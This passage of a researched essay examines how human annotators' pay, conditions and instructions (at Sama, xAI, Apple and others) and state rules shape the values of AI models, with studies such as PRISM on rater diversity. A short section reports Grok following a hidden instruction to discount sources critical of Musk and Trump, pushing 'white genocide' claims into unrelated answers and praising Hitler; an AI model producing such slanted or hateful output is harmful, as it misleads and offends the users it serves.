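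The annotators had mixed feelings about losing the project. Managers explained that they no longer wanted to expose staff to such content, and one annotator recalled replying that "it was a way to provide for our families". Most moved to work without the monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, and others lost their jobs. Sama stopped all content moderation and language work in 2023. Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores companies on labour standards, has since assessed Sama's data work and published a summary of changes the company made.

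### How working conditions reach the labels

The Sama annotators said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. The difference affects whether annotators had time to read the text properly before labelling it. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000, and most adults need about four minutes to read 1,000 words. At 250 passages a shift, an annotator had just over two minutes for each, not enough to finish the long ones. At 70, an annotator had nearly eight minutes for each.

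Annotators elsewhere describe similar pressure. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers in 2025. Employers gave 69 percent of them an expected time for each task, and more than half of this group thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. One worker was paid for five minutes to check a video for rule violations, even if the video lasted three hours.

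Dias (2026) reports in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* that people in Brazil who fact-checked posts for Meta through the vendor Appen had about 90 seconds per post, and that some asked ChatGPT to classify the posts. When annotators do this, a developer pays for human judgments and receives a model's instead. Appen and Meta did not answer Dias's questions about the work.

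Tests against the developer's own answers can change the mix of opinions even if nobody intends them to. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of research on the method, lists agreement with experts as a standard criterion for keeping annotators. Consider again two groups who disagree on contested questions, one choosing answer A 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. Suppose the researchers favour A on these questions, and both groups match the researchers on 90 percent of all other questions. The average match on the whole test then depends on how many contested questions it contains:

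| Contested questions in the test | Group 1's match with researchers | Group 2's match with researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 89% | 83% |
| 25% | 87.5% | 72.5% |
| 50% | 85% | 55% |

With a cutoff of 75 percent, the average member of group 2 passes when a tenth of the questions are contested and fails when a quarter are. If the developer started with equal numbers from each group and the test removed all of group 2, the reward gap in favour of A would rise from 0 to +1.39. Nobody would have asked the candidates their opinions, and the developer might think it had measured only care and skill.

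Companies keep checking annotators' work after hiring them. A GlobalLogic worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that annotators had to reach 97 percent accuracy, although the guidance did not cover many of the answers they were rating. A former worker at Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, said a non-expert had marked down their work even though they were an expert in business. Managers often discouraged appeals and advised workers to improve their average by completing more tasks.

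In the same survey, 31 percent of respondents said an employer had suspended them, and 88 percent of those received no pay during the suspension. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes a worker whose account Outlier closed before paying for about $20 to $30 of work. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions.

This evidence does not show that vendors suspend people for their moral views, but only 14 percent of the surveyed workers found their employer's standards completely clear. An annotator who doesn't know what causes a suspension has good reason to pick the answer they expect the checker to pick, and the resulting label then records what the annotator thinks the company wants.

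### Values or labour

Some of the InstructGPT annotators' values probably entered the model, because OpenAI trained it on their sentences and rankings and told them to use their best judgment on hard trade-offs. But the company had selected them for agreeing with its researchers and kept correcting them through the instructions and the chat room. The annotators' views were most likely to reach the model when the researchers shared them or when they concerned matters that neither the selection test nor the instructions covered. Hiring Filipinos and Bangladeshis therefore did not make the training representative of opinion in the Philippines or Bangladesh.

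The Sama annotators contributed mainly labour. OpenAI chose to detect sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, and very few people in any country would want a chatbot to produce the worst of this material. The annotators' values could affect the labels only in borderline cases.

Perrigo describes one such case, a story that begins with a rape but in which the victim later appears to respond willingly. The annotator asked OpenAI whether to label it as sexual violence. The document contains no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment. If the company answered, its view of consent went into the training data; otherwise, the annotator's may have. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many passages raised similar questions, or how the detector treated them.

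One moral judgment by Sama's staff had a large effect. According to the company, its East African team objected to the request for illegal images, and Sama then cancelled its work for OpenAI. The objection was not used to train the detector.

### Outsourcing chains and pay

By 2026 the biggest technology companies were buying such work through many intermediaries. Silva reports in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* that the Dutch research centre SOMO identified at least 30 vendors working for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia from public sources. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Twenty of the 30 were headquartered in the United States, but much of the work is done in poorer countries. The list is probably incomplete because the companies seldom name their suppliers.

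A single client can account for 14 to 48 percent of a vendor's revenue, so vendors have reason to accept its prices and deadlines. Google provided about 30 percent of Appen's revenue when it ended their contract in 2024. A year earlier, American workers on the project had won a pay rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it wanted to improve efficiency, and the timing alone does not prove that the pay rise was the reason.

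Vendors competing for a client's project may push annotators to hurry, which can lead to less careful labels. A worker for a subcontractor on Google projects told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a manager had warned the team to work faster or lose their jobs, because the vendor had not yet secured the project.

*Fragmented Responsibility* (2026), published by the German development agency GIZ, argues that outsourcing separates the companies that profit from data work from those legally responsible for working conditions. Outsourcing also separates annotators from the people whose values they are applying. Dias found that vendors often hide the client's name from workers and make them sign confidentiality agreements. Annotators who don't know which developer they are working for cannot object to its aims.

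American annotators earn more than those in Nairobi, but many are still poor. In a survey, AWU-CWA and TechEquity found a median wage of $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents received public assistance, and only 30 percent said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. The organisers recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances may have been more likely to take part, and the survey cannot establish average pay for the whole workforce.

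The companies dispute some of the criticism. Amazon referred SOMO to its supply chain standards, which require suppliers to treat workers with dignity. Appen said it now pays all contributors at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage. Scale AI called Fairwork's assessment too subjective. It said its contractors choose their own hours and that safeguards keep their earnings at or above the local minimum.

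Still, complaints have continued. The human rights group Equidem reported that workers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines had faced retaliation for organising. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI replied that it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims, and Meta replied that it requires vendors to provide trained support staff around the clock. The Global Fairness Initiative's *GFI Report Exposes Systematic Labor Violations in Global Data Supply Chains* (2026) again describes widespread violations of labour rights in East Africa.

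### Why workers value the jobs

All 19 InstructGPT annotators who answered OpenAI's survey were glad to have done the work, and 17 thought the pay was fair. Those who did not reply may have been less happy, but the annotators had direct contact with the researchers and clear instructions, which many data workers lack.

The American workers in the 2025 survey liked being able to work from home and choose their hours. About a third reported a disability. Some could not hold a conventional job because they were ill, and others because they were caring for someone. A woman who evaluates internet safety for the vendor Telus works while her daughter plays and naps, because she cannot afford childcare. Some of the people judging AI output therefore also do unpaid care work, but no vendor in these accounts uses that experience as a reason to have them judge answers about care.

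Many respondents wanted to keep their jobs if pay and conditions improved, so cancelling a harmful project, as Sama did, is an incomplete remedy. When asked what benefits they would like, 63 percent chose paid time for wellness and 51 percent chose better health insurance, compared with 35 percent who chose the right to refuse disturbing material.

Some workers have begun to study and organise their trade. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* describes the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which data workers do research in their own communities, and Turkopticon, a mutual aid group for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Kenyan workers have founded the Data Labelers Association. These projects give annotators a public voice on their working conditions, but no say in the instructions they must apply.

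### The move to specialists

Developers now also recruit annotators for advanced knowledge, partly because judging a model's legal briefs or proofs takes expertise. Vendors such as Mercor and Turing have grown with this demand. The AI for Social Impact newsletter *Deep Dive* puts Mercor's 2026 workforce at more than 30,000 contractors, who together earn more than $2 million a day. That averages roughly $67 per contractor per day, but the newsletter does not state their hours, so hourly pay cannot be calculated. Some specialists could earn many times what others do.

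A higher degree does not guarantee specialist work or pay. AWU-CWA and TechEquity interviewed a scientist with a PhD whose employer had advertised for biology experts but, apart from one task, assigned the same work as it gave people without advanced degrees. Contract work is also not limited to highly paid experts, since independent contractors in their survey earned a median of $20.50 an hour.

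Specialists can judge facts well, such as the dose of a medicine, but expertise in biology or law gives no one special authority on whether a daughter should leave her job for her father. A developer that uses the same specialists to judge such answers gets its moral feedback from a group that is probably even better educated than the InstructGPT annotators and no more representative of the public.

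### What developers disclose about annotators

OpenAI's account of the InstructGPT annotators, based partly on 19 survey replies, is unusually detailed. *Decoding Alignment* found no further information of this kind for GPT-4 or later work. OpenAI does not name its outsourcing partners, so TIME learned about the Nairobi workforce from interviews and leaked or shared documents.

Disclosure in general has become worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they reveal about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect changes to the indicators and the list of companies, but some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. OpenAI's score dropped by 14 points. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, it fell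 from second place in 2023 to second from last in 2025. IBM scored 95, which suggests that a company can reveal far more than most do and remain commercially viable.

Three of the indicators measure whether a company discloses its five largest sources of human-generated data, the instructions given to the people who produce it, and those people's pay, location and labour protections. Silva writes that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used.

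A developer could get full marks on these three indicators and still leave the origin of its model's values largely unknown. None of them covers annotators' age, education or beliefs, how often they disagree with each other, or how many the developer rejects for disagreeing with its staff. OpenAI published some of this information for InstructGPT in 2022, so developers today have a precedent.

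## Instructions to annotators at xAI and Apple, and rules set by states

The InstructGPT annotators had to rely on their own judgment wherever OpenAI's instructions gave no answer. A developer that wants less of that judgment can write longer and more specific instructions. To see how much this could change the training signal, take again the two groups of annotators who choose answer A 80 percent and 20 percent of the time. Suppose the instructions now favour answer B, and annotators vote as before whenever they don't follow them:

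| Judgments that follow the instruction | Reward gap (rA-rB), 70/30 pool | Reward gap (rA-rB), 40/60 pool |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.49 | -0.24 |
| 50% | -0.80 | -1.27 |
| 90% | -2.72 | -3.08 |

If half the judgments follow the instruction, both pools favour B. If 90 percent do, one pool chooses B about 94 percent of the time and the other about 96 percent, so it hardly matters whom the developer recruited. Few companies would tell annotators so bluntly which answer to choose, but some of xAI's instructions came close.

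### xAI's document for its tutors

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to compete with chatbots he considered too "woke", a mostly critical word for progressive views on subjects such as race and gender. The company makes the chatbot Grok and calls its annotators AI tutors. In February 2025 Business Insider described internal documents that xAI used to train the tutors. Snoswell's *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* recounts that tutors had to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Grok was not supposed to impose an opinion that confirmed or denied a user's bias, or to claim that both sides of a debate had merit when they did not.

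Rumage's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* adds, from the same investigation, that xAI told reviewers to challenge Grok's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics. Employees flagged one answer, which said that a diversity quota at Disney could help support "meaningful representation", as a violation of xAI's principles. According to *Grok AI*, a newsletter's brief summary of the leak, xAI wanted Grok to give "a hard yes" when asked whether people can be racist against white people. xAI also told tutors to treat racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism as "social phobias" that Grok should avoid unless prompted. One worker told Business Insider that they seemed to be "training the MAGA version of ChatGPT", a reference to Donald Trump's slogan.

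Some of these rules seem reasonable, since an assistant shouldn't pretend that the evidence is evenly divided when it isn't. But someone has to decide which debates are settled, and xAI kept that decision for itself. The "hard yes" goes further, because the answer depends partly on what racism means. People who use the word for any prejudice based on race would agree with xAI. Others reserve it for a system in which one racial group holds power over another, and a tutor who held that view would have to reward an answer they thought was wrong. In Coyne's terms this is extension, because the tutor applies the designers' view.

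The instructions could also affect answers to questions that nobody at xAI had in mind. Suppose a woman asks whether to leave her job to look after her father, and Grok replies that families expect too much of daughters. A tutor told to challenge feminist answers might give this reply a lower rating. Published accounts of the instructions do not mention caring for relatives, so the rating would depend on how broadly the tutor read the rule.

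### What happened to Grok's answers

The documents show what xAI told its workers, but not how many tutors complied or how much of Grok's training relied on their judgments. Early in 2025, Grok did not behave as if the instructions had worked. The commentary *Grok Grok* found it "rather woke" and strongly opposed to both Trump and Musk. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Has a Problem* describes conservative users disappointed that Grok would not confirm their beliefs. Musk blamed "woke" text on the internet, which is plausible because models are pretrained on internet text before they are trained on human feedback.

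The New York Times later put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of Grok, and FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) summarises the results. By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved the answers to more than half the questions to the right, particularly on government and the economy. The answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Discrimination was among the subjects the tutor document covered most explicitly, so the leftward shift is hard to reconcile with the idea that tutors had simply transferred xAI's views to the model.

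The newspaper's test also cannot isolate the tutors' influence on the answers that moved right, because xAI was rewriting Grok's system prompt too, the instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation. Lucas Hansen, a programmer quoted by Fortune (2025), attributed the rightward tilt in July to such a change. A new system prompt changes answers immediately, without any training. According to eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers*, Grok was naming low fertility as the greatest risk by the morning after one intervention by Musk's team. Musk often raises that subject.

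*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) documents serious failures of this method. In February 2025 Grok revealed an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and withdrew the instruction. In May, after what the company called an unauthorised change, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball. In July xAI told it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, and it then praised Hitler. Musk also asked users of his social network X for politically incorrect facts to train Grok on. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man. Snoswell notes that nobody outside xAI knows whether it used any of them.

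### The cut of 500 generalist tutors

On Friday 12 September 2025, xAI dismissed at least 500 of the roughly 1,500 people on its annotation team. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, drawing on Business Insider, reports that the company had asked the team the evening before to take tests in areas such as coding, finance and medicine. More than 200 people had completed them by the Friday morning deadline. In the dismissal email, xAI said it no longer needed most generalist tutors, whose varied work included annotating videos and writing. Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* reports that when Reuters asked for comment, xAI pointed to a post promising to expand its specialist team tenfold.

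The email gives no political reason, and nothing in these accounts suggests that xAI chose whom to dismiss based on their opinions. But the cut may still have changed whose judgment shaped Grok. With fewer generalists, xAI had to rely more on specialists or models to judge answers about marriage, religion or ageing parents, or collect less feedback on them.

The team has kept changing. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk's xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok 'AI Tutors'* mentions further layoffs in March 2026, which extended beyond the training organisation, and a later pause in hiring. In June 2026 xAI put an engineer from Starlink, Musk's satellite internet service, in charge of the tutors. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) describes the tutors as hundreds of experts in subjects from finance to science.

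### Apple's instructions before and after March 2025

About 200 people in Barcelona annotate data for Apple's models at the office of TransPerfect, a translation and data company. In September 2025 Politico compared two sets of instructions they had used, one from 2024 to early 2025 and another issued in March 2025, shortly after Trump returned to office. 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* and MobileSyrup's *How Apple has trained its AI to respond to Trump's nonsense* (2025) give these differences:

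| Subject | 2024 instructions | March 2025 instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerance | Harmful; includes "a reluctance to embrace diversity and equality" | Section removed, but discrimination still harmful |
| Systemic racism | Mentioned | Removed |
| Sensitive topics | Include LGBTQ+ rights, gun control and disputed territories in general | Also diversity policies, vaccines, elections, Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir and Taiwan |
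| A user asks why Trump supporters are "so radical" | Possible discrimination by political affiliation | "Radical" may be inflammatory, and applying it to the whole group may be stereotyping |
| Mentions of Trump | 3 | 11 |

AppleInsider's *Apple's AI training guideline update twisted into political conspiracy* explains that annotators must look closely at answers on topics listed as sensitive, which need more context and evidence. The assistant can still discuss these topics and doesn't have to take a particular side. On diversity policies, for example, an annotator following the old instructions could have read an answer opposing a hiring quota as intolerant and scored it down, while under the new ones the same annotator would check whether an answer on either side was careful enough.

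The instructions for the question about Trump supporters changed less than the headlines implied. Both versions treated the question's wording as a problem, and the newer one gave a longer explanation. Politico itself found no change in how the model should ultimately behave towards Trump.

Apple said that claims it had "shifted this approach or policy are completely false", and that it regularly updates the topics it uses for evaluation. TransPerfect's co-chief executive, Phil Shawe, also called the claims completely false and said the company had received more than 70 updates in a year, none of which changed any policy. 9to5Mac observes that Apple did not deny the specific edits. The denials and the comparison can both be true if "policy" means the four broad principles that Apple publishes and the edits concern only how annotators apply them. But annotators work from the instructions,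 so these edits can still affect their judgments.

Politico's evidence does not show why Apple changed its guidelines. The US order on "woke AI" came four months after the March document, so Apple cannot have been complying with it. But by March the administration was already attacking companies, including Apple, over their diversity policies. Wynne, in *Regarding Apple's AI guidelines shift*, sees the edits as correcting rules that had unintentionally built one political outlook into the system. The comparison also includes no test of Apple's models before and after March, so the effect on their answers is unknown.

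### China's rules for training data and annotators

In China, both companies and the state influence annotation instructions. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in effect since 15 August 2023, apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China. Companies and universities that develop models without offering them to the public are exempt.

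Article 4 of the Measures requires providers to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and equality. It forbids output that incites people to subvert state power or that undermines national unity. Providers must also prevent discrimination when they select training data, for example by ethnicity, belief, sex or age. Article 7 requires them to use lawful sources and to work to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse.

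Article 8 of the Measures requires a provider to write clear and workable rules for its annotators, train them, and check samples of their labels. China's national cybersecurity standards committee gave more detail in a technical document of February 2024, TC260-003. It called for separate rules on usefulness and safety, and the safety rules had to cover 31 listed risks, beginning with violations of core socialist values. A national standard on annotation security, GB/T 45674-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. As a recommended standard, it does not bind providers by itself, but it gives them a recognised way to meet their duties under the Measures.

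These rules leave a good deal to the provider or its annotators, who still have to choose between harmony and equality when the two conflict. An answer that puts harmony first might favour the daughter who goes home to nurse her father, while one that puts equality first might favour asking her brother to do half. The rules leave much less room for choice on questions about the state. Snoswell mentions that the Chinese model DeepSeek censors discussion of Tiananmen Square, where the army crushed protests in 1989. He gives this as an example of a filter that blocks answers, but users can't tell from a refusal alone whether annotators had any part in it.

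### The US order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must be truthful, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's output unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

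The order does not bind developers who don't sell to the government. It states that the federal government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market. Companies that sell to agencies have to accept the principles in their contracts. If an agency ends a contract because a model does not comply, the vendor may have to bear some of the costs, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025).

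The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies for the president, issued the detailed guidance in December 2025. Its director, Russell Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, requires agencies to obtain at least four things from a vendor:

- the policy on acceptable use
- a summary document about the model, the system or the data
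- resources that help people use the model properly
- a way for users to report output that violates the principles

An agency that wants more information can ask about system prompts, content filters, tests for political bias and changes made to satisfy a foreign government, which would include adjustments to comply with China's Measures. It can also ask which training work took place abroad, and in which country. The answers could reveal annotation in Nairobi or Barcelona, but the guidance does not mention annotators, their opinions or their instructions. It also advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as a model's parameters.

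The neutrality principle covers only what developers do intentionally. eWeek reports that researchers cited by the New York Times attribute the leftward lean of most chatbots to their training data and to feedback that encourages "kind and fair" answers. An unintended lean would seem to fall outside the principle, while xAI's instruction to look for "woke ideology" looks closer to what the principle forbids. xAI has had an agreement to offer Grok to federal agencies since September 2025. If an agency covered by the guidance has ordered Grok since 11 December 2025, the order should include both principles. The agency could also ask how tutors judge political answers, but it doesn't have to.

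The order itself takes a position on diversity, equity and inclusion. Its text in the Federal Register calls it one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI. One of its examples is a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but complied for people of other races. A rule could forbid such unequal treatment without taking a position on diversity policy in general. The guidance is more restrained in tone, and Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) points out that "woke" appears in it only as part of the order's name.

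Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. In a May 2026 letter, the Department of Energy (2026) describes the principles as mandatory in all new solicitations and orders for language models. The guidance exempts national security systems but encourages their managers to follow it. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of contracts agencies had already signed. An agency may therefore learn whether a vendor considers its model neutral, but not who judged the answers or by what standard.

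### The case for central instructions

Without instructions, an assistant's answers on Kashmir or Taiwan would depend partly on which of 200 annotators in Barcelona judged them. Even with instructions, the InstructGPT annotators often disagreed. Users can fairly expect an assistant to treat similar questions alike, and giving annotators the same written instructions is the easiest way to achieve this.

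Instructions can also correct the annotators' own bias. If annotators mark down answers in African American English, a developer could keep them and tell them to ignore dialect unless it affects the meaning. Wynne defends Apple on similar grounds, but the bias he wants to remove came from the earlier instructions. Correcting a bias requires a standard for unbiased answers, and people disagree much more about that standard for diversity policy than for dialect.

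Accountability may be the best argument for written instructions. A written instruction has an author, and other people can object to it. Politico could compare Apple's two documents line by line, which nobody could have done with the unwritten opinions of 200 annotators. But outsiders saw the Apple and xAI documents only because someone leaked them. After the unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt in May 2025, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. Developers could also publish their annotation instructions and require review before anyone changes them.

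A mistaken instruction affects every label it covers, while one annotator's mistake affects only a small share of the labels. The instruction also hides the disagreement among annotators that might have exposed the mistake. In the example at the start of this section, 90 percent compliance produces preference data in which about 19 out of 20 judgments favour B, although most people in the 70/30 pool preferred A. A developer could record the disagreement by asking annotators for two judgments on contested questions, one under the instructions and one of their own, and training only on the first. Comparing the two would show how far the instructions had moved the result.

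## PRISM and the test of whether different raters produce different models

OpenAI's tests on InstructGPT could not show whether annotators from other backgrounds would have produced a different model. To find out, researchers need judgments from a much wider range of people and a record of who made each one. They must then train separate models on different groups' judgments and compare their behavior. Several teams have collected such judgments since 2023, and at least one has trained separate models on them.

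### Who took part in PRISM

PRISM is a collection of conversations between people and language models from late 2023. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, describes 1,500 participants who were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. Each filled in a survey on age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education and work, described their values in their own words, and wrote instructions for an ideal AI model. Of these participants, 1,396 then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. An anonymous ID links each rating to the rater's survey, which the InstructGPT data did not allow.

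The team asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them, such as family or religion, and two about something that people around them disagreed on. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", stored as a number from 1 to 100, and then continued with the highest-rated model. Unlike Apple's annotators, who had to apply a document, PRISM's participants received no guidelines on what makes an answer good and relied on their own opinion.

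Many PRISM participants did not care much whether a model shared their values. Before the conversations, they rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness each averaged between 86 and 89. Reflecting the participant's values averaged 54, with ratings spread widely on both sides.

Kirk and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, at £9 an hour. They matched their British and American samples to the census by age, ethnicity and gender, and set quotas for the rest of the world so that no region would dominate. The full sample still leans towards white, Western and educated people. Everyone in it speaks English, so a woman in Bangladesh who speaks only Bengali could not have taken part, regardless of the quotas.

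### How model rankings change with the raters

Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by how often each one beat the others, first across all participants and then by region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall. A small Llama model from Meta fell seven places in Asia, and a small model from the French company Mistral rose seven in Africa. Topic also mattered, since some models did well in conversations about controversies and badly in ordinary ones. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because the order of the top ten models varied considerably across random samples of 100 people.

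The team also tested what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew random groups of different sizes and kinds from the American sample, let each group pick the model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited the other participants. Groups of ten made bad choices more often than groups of 100. Groups of 100 men tended to pick models that suited the population less well than those picked by representative groups of the same size.

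The models chosen by groups of 100 white participants seemed to suit the population as a whole slightly better than those chosen by representative groups, but they suited non-white participants worse. A developer that looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white group. No model could have pleased everyone. Even the most popular one had only a 45 percent chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared with three others.

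PRISM's models are now old, and most of its national samples are small. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a larger project with 23,404 participants in the UK and the US and 28 newer models. Each participant chose a topic and sent messages to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, the participant picked an overall winner or declared a tie, then did the same for four narrower qualities. The team fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties and adjusts each model's score by the rater's age, ethnicity and politics, then weighted the results to match the census.

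Age divided the raters most. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Petrova and colleagues did not estimate a separate effect for country, so this one gap between older Americans and older Britons cannot establish a national difference.

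Ranks also exaggerate small differences. Many of the lower-placed models had almost the same score, so a slight change of opinion could move one of them several places. All three researchers work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and sells access to such samples, so they have a commercial interest in showing that samples matter.

HUMAINE also tells us more about usefulness than about values. People were looking for information in 72 percent of the conversations and wanted personal advice in only about 11 percent. Participants called a tie in 65 percent of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10 percent when choosing an overall winner. Either the models behaved equally well, or conversations about topics such as football and recipes gave them little chance to behave badly.

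### Training models on one group's feedback

Rankings show which finished model people like, but not whether training on those people's judgments would change a model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*.

They took gender-related prompts from existing safety and bias tests and generated answers with a model that had no safety training, so that some would be offensive. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific. Each rated five answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. That gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers, with about three raters per answer. The raters disagreed at least slightly in 85 percent of cases.

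The team then trained separate models on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants, using the same number of ratings from each side. They repeated this with seven open models of between 1 and 14 billion parameters, trained by direct preference optimisation. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers of the trained models, and the team pooled the seven results:

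| Groups compared | Quality | Difference in participants' ratings | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Toxicity | Men's ratings 18% lower | Model trained on women's ratings 3.5 points less toxic |
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | Conservatives' ratings 27% higher | Model trained on liberals' ratings 4.9 points more aware |
| White and Black participants | Emotional awareness | Black participants' ratings 44% higher | Model trained on white participants' ratings 4.6 points more aware |

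All three differences between models were statistically significant but modest, at 3 to 5 percentage points. They were also specific to the quality being rated. Training on women's toxicity ratings made no clear difference to emotional awareness, and training on liberals' or white participants' ratings of emotional awareness made no clear difference to toxicity. In this experiment, then, different raters did produce different models.

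The much larger percentages for the participants can't be compared directly with those for the models because they are on a different scale. The participants' percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, which estimates odds. "44 percent higher" therefore probably refers to the odds of a higher rating, which could amount to a fraction of a point on a five-point scale.

The last row of the table also seems contradictory, since Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the same answers, but the model trained on their ratings scored lower for it. One likely reason is that generous raters approve answers that stricter raters would mark down, so their ratings push the model less hard towards emotional awareness. But GPT-4o-mini gave the scores. If Black participants see emotional awareness in answers that GPT-4o-mini scores low, the model trained on their ratings might be the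 more emotionally aware one by their standard. Ali and colleagues call the higher scores improvements, but their experiment shows only that the models differ. Deciding which is better would require asking each group to judge the models' answers.

Technical choices mattered more than the raters' identity. The team trained models on everyone's toxicity ratings, combined in five ways, and compared them with untrained models:

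| How the team combined the ratings | Reduction in toxicity (points) |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 24.2 |
| Averaged the ratings of each answer | 22.9 |
| Took the majority's rating | 15.8 |
| Took one rater's rating at random | 14.6 |
| Kept only answers on which all raters agreed | 3.9 |

Using the majority vote instead of every rating lowered the score by 8.4 points, more than twice the gap between models trained on women's ratings and those trained on men's. Replacing the five-point scale with a choice between two options lowered it by 4.4 points, also more than that gap.

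Ali and colleagues conclude that keeping disagreement makes models safer. The full agreement rule was at a disadvantage because it discarded most of the data, so the better comparison is between averaging and majority voting, which both reduce each answer to one rating. Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it hides who disagreed with whom. The benefit may therefore come more from preserving the strength of people's reactions, which a majority vote discards, than from including minority views.

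The experiment has other limits. The prompts all dealt with gender, a topic on which one would expect women and men to differ. The participants lived in two rich Western countries, and the sample had too few conservatives, older people and gender minorities. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time. Its random errors would largely cancel out over many answers, but a consistent bias toward one style of answer would not, and could account for part of a difference as small as 4 points. The study did not test whether the models gave different advice on, for example, a daughter's duty to her father.

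### Close averages and divided individuals

Other research suggests that a rater's demographic group is a weak predictor of their judgments. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets in which 2,614 American annotators had judged texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety. They trained the language model Llama 3 to predict the rating a particular person would give to a particular text. One version received only the text. A second also received the person's age, gender, race and education, and a third received the text and an ID number for each person.

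For annotators whose other ratings the model had seen in training, demographic details improved the predictions somewhat, and the ID number improved them much more. For new annotators, the demographic details made almost no difference. The details helped mainly when an annotator had a combination of traits that nobody else in the test shared. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a degree, that description identifies her just as an ID number would, and the model can learn her personal rating habits from it. Descriptions shared by many annotators gave no consistent benefit.

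Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators' traits explained less than 10 percent of the variance in their ratings. They don't claim that background never matters, and when researchers chose texts about race and anti-Black prejudice, the annotators' race did affect what they found offensive. By choosing gender-related prompts, Ali and colleagues may likewise have brought out differences between women and men.

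A trait can explain little about individuals' choices and still matter to a developer. Suppose 60 percent of one group prefer answer A, and 40 percent of another group of the same size do. Group membership then explains only 4 percent of the variance in people's choices, and guessing a person's choice from their group will be wrong four times in ten. But a developer that recruits only from the first group gets a reward gap of +0.41 in favour of A, and one that recruits only from the second gets -0.41. This happens because a slight preference shared by most members of a large pool remains after errors about individuals cancel out.

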